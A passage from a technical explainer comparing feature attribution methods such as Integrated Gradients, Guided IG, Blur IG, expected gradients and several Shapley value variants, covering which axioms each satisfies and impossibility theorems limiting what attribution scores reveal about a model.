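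Guided IG also violates affine scale invariance, which is a more serious problem for tabular data. For $\min(1,\ 2x_1 + 0.8x_2)$, it gave 0.2 to $x_1$ and 0.8 to $x_2$. If we measure $x_1$ in a unit a quarter of the size, it runs from 0 to 4 and its slope falls from 2 to 0.5. Guided IG now moves $x_1$ first, so $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. IG's scores don't change with the unit.

Blur IG gives up symmetry between features in exchange for a blur that treats all directions and scales alike. Xu and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and affine scale invariance. Lundstrom and colleagues show that this claim fails for the same reason as the 2017 claim, and that adding the axiom of non-decreasing positivity repairs it. But the repaired theorem covers only monotone paths, and the blur path isn't monotone. For example, a pixel of average brightness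 next to a bright spot starts and ends at the average but brightens in between.

Such detours can make a method violate the new axiom, as they do in Spectral IG. When the function was the product of two pixels, Spectral IG attributed −0.22 to a pixel that was black in both the baseline and the input, even though raising either pixel never lowers the product.

Expected gradients averages path-method attributions over many baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues adapt the axioms to a distribution of baselines and find that the method satisfies them all. The adapted symmetry axiom applies only if the distribution is also symmetric in the two features. If three-quarters of the baselines are (0, 1) and the rest are (1, 0), the scores for $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) are 0.75 and 0.25, even though the function is symmetric in its features.

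The entries in the next table follow from the definitions of the methods and assume exact integrals where a method uses them.

| Method | Completeness | Linearity | Dummy | Symmetry | Non-decreasing positivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected gradients | relative to the average output | yes | yes | if the baselines treat the features alike | yes |
| Blur IG | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
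| Spectral IG | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| DIG | yes | yes, for fixed embeddings | yes | no | yes |
| Manifold IG | between the decoded images | yes | yes | no | no |
| Guided IG | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Split IG | up to the chosen share | no | yes | yes | yes |
| IDGI, on the straight line | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropy-regularized IG, on the straight line | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

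Counting the entries wouldn't give a sensible ranking, because IDGI fails only linearity yet can give half the credit to a feature that never changes.

### No axiom chooses the baseline

All of these axioms take the baseline as given. IG satisfies them whether the baseline is a black image, a white image or an arbitrary photograph, so they can't be used to choose between these baselines. Proportionality is stated for a zero baseline, but only because zero means "no demand" in cost sharing.

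Affine scale invariance comes closest to restricting the choice of baseline, because it requires the user to convert the baseline along with the data. If we extended the axiom to the rule for choosing a baseline, "always use zero" would fail, because 0 °C and 0 °F are different temperatures. "Use the average of the training data" would pass, because the average converts along with the data, but so would the median or a randomly chosen training example. The extended axiom would therefore exclude some careless choices without identifying a correct one.

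### Several Shapley values, each with its own axioms

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* finds a similar problem with Shapley values. Shapley's theorem starts from a function $v(S)$ that assigns a value to every subset $S$ of the features, and identifies a unique way to divide the total. But a network needs a value for every feature, so the user has to decide what its output would be if some were missing. The paper compares several definitions:

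- Baseline Shapley gives the missing features their baseline values.
- Random Baseline Shapley averages this over baselines from a distribution.
- Conditional Expectations Shapley averages the output over the examples that match the input on the features in $S$.

Each definition satisfies Shapley's axioms for its own $v$, but the scores can differ greatly. Suppose the data are split equally between the points (1, 1) and (1, 2), except for a rare third point at (5, 5). The model computes $x_2^2$ and ignores $x_1$. Its output is 25 at (5, 5) and about 2.5 on average, so the two features' scores at (5, 5) must sum to about 22.5.

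The conditional version gives each feature 11.25. It gives credit to $x_1$ because $x_1 = 5$ occurs only with $x_2 = 5$, so knowing $x_1$ reveals the output. Random Baseline Shapley gives all 22.5 to $x_2$. In a fairness audit, the conditional version could make a model appear to use a protected feature that it ignores. For a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, the conditional version gave those seven nonzero scores, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

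IG is also related to the Shapley value. We can divide each feature's change into $m$ small steps, treat every step as a separate feature and average the scores over all orders of the steps. With $m = 1$, this is Baseline Shapley. As $m$ grows, the paths concentrate around the straight line, and for a smooth model the scores approach those of IG.

The paper gives each of the two methods its own uniqueness theorem, using proportionality for IG and demand monotonicity for Baseline Shapley. Demand monotonicity says that if the output never falls as a feature increases, increasing that feature can't lower its score. IG violates this for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline, where $x_1$ gets 0.9 at (0.9, 1) but 0 at (1.1, 1). Baseline Shapley gives it 0.45 and 0.5. (For a similar example at (5, 1), the paper prints Baseline Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5, but its own definition gives 0.5 each.)

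Baseline Shapley violates proportionality, as the cube of the sum showed. Each method therefore violates the axiom that distinguishes the other, and the choice between them depends on which violation matters more for the question.

### What a score can't reveal about the model

An attribution can satisfy all the axioms and still not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers users who want to know how the output changes when one feature moves slightly from its current value. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help.

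Suppose income is the only feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. One model computes $F(x) = x$. Another computes $3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $2 - x$ after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives income a score of 1 in both. But a slightly higher income would raise the output of the first model and lower the output of the second.

The theorem generalizes this example to any two behaviours near the input. Suppose the user decides between them using only the attributions. Specificity is the probability of correctly recognizing the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second, each measured on the model for which the user does worst. Then

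$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always giving the same answer achieves 1 + 0 = 1. In this sense, the attributions are no better than random guessing. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that users will be wrong half the time about real networks.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness.
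- If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature's score depends only on its own function. Bilodeau and colleagues call this linearity, but it is weaker than the usual axiom.
- At least some of the baselines lie outside the range of feature values that the user is asking about.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

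Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to Shapley values and IG. Their IG formula averages over baselines, so it also covers expected gradients. Any path method with a given baseline, including Guided IG and Blur IG, satisfies the weak form of linearity, because the path doesn't matter when features don't interact. IDGI doesn't satisfy it, but still gives both income models a score of 1. Choosing a better path therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

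The theorem limits what users can infer from methods that satisfy its two axioms. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but IG satisfies both axioms.

Trained networks might still avoid the worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied a feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked how well the attributions predicted which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. IG and Shapley values were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to chance, so those results don't reveal a weakness specific to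 IG.

IG's poor result on the direction of the effect may be partly due to the test's assumption that a high score means increasing the feature raises the output. With the average as the baseline, a below-average feature with a positive slope gets a negative score, because $x_i - x'_i$ is negative. IG generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, which fits this explanation, since features then rarely fall below their baseline values. A user who knows the baseline could divide each score by $x_i - x'_i$ to recover the average slope. This would correct the sign, but it wouldn't distinguish the two income models, whose average slopes are the same.

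### Narrower questions have answers

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, a user can check the plain gradient if the neighbourhood around the input is small enough, or run the model at random values of the feature if it is larger.

Suppose the output can't change by more than $L$ per unit of the feature. To find out whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, the user runs the model $n$ times. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test of this kind never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

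$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, exceeding 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

A doctor who wants to know whether a patient's predicted risk would fall if only blood sugar returned to 90 can change that value and run the model again. If blood sugar interacts with the other features, its IG score from a baseline where blood sugar is 90 can differ from the change in predicted risk, even though IG satisfies every axiom.
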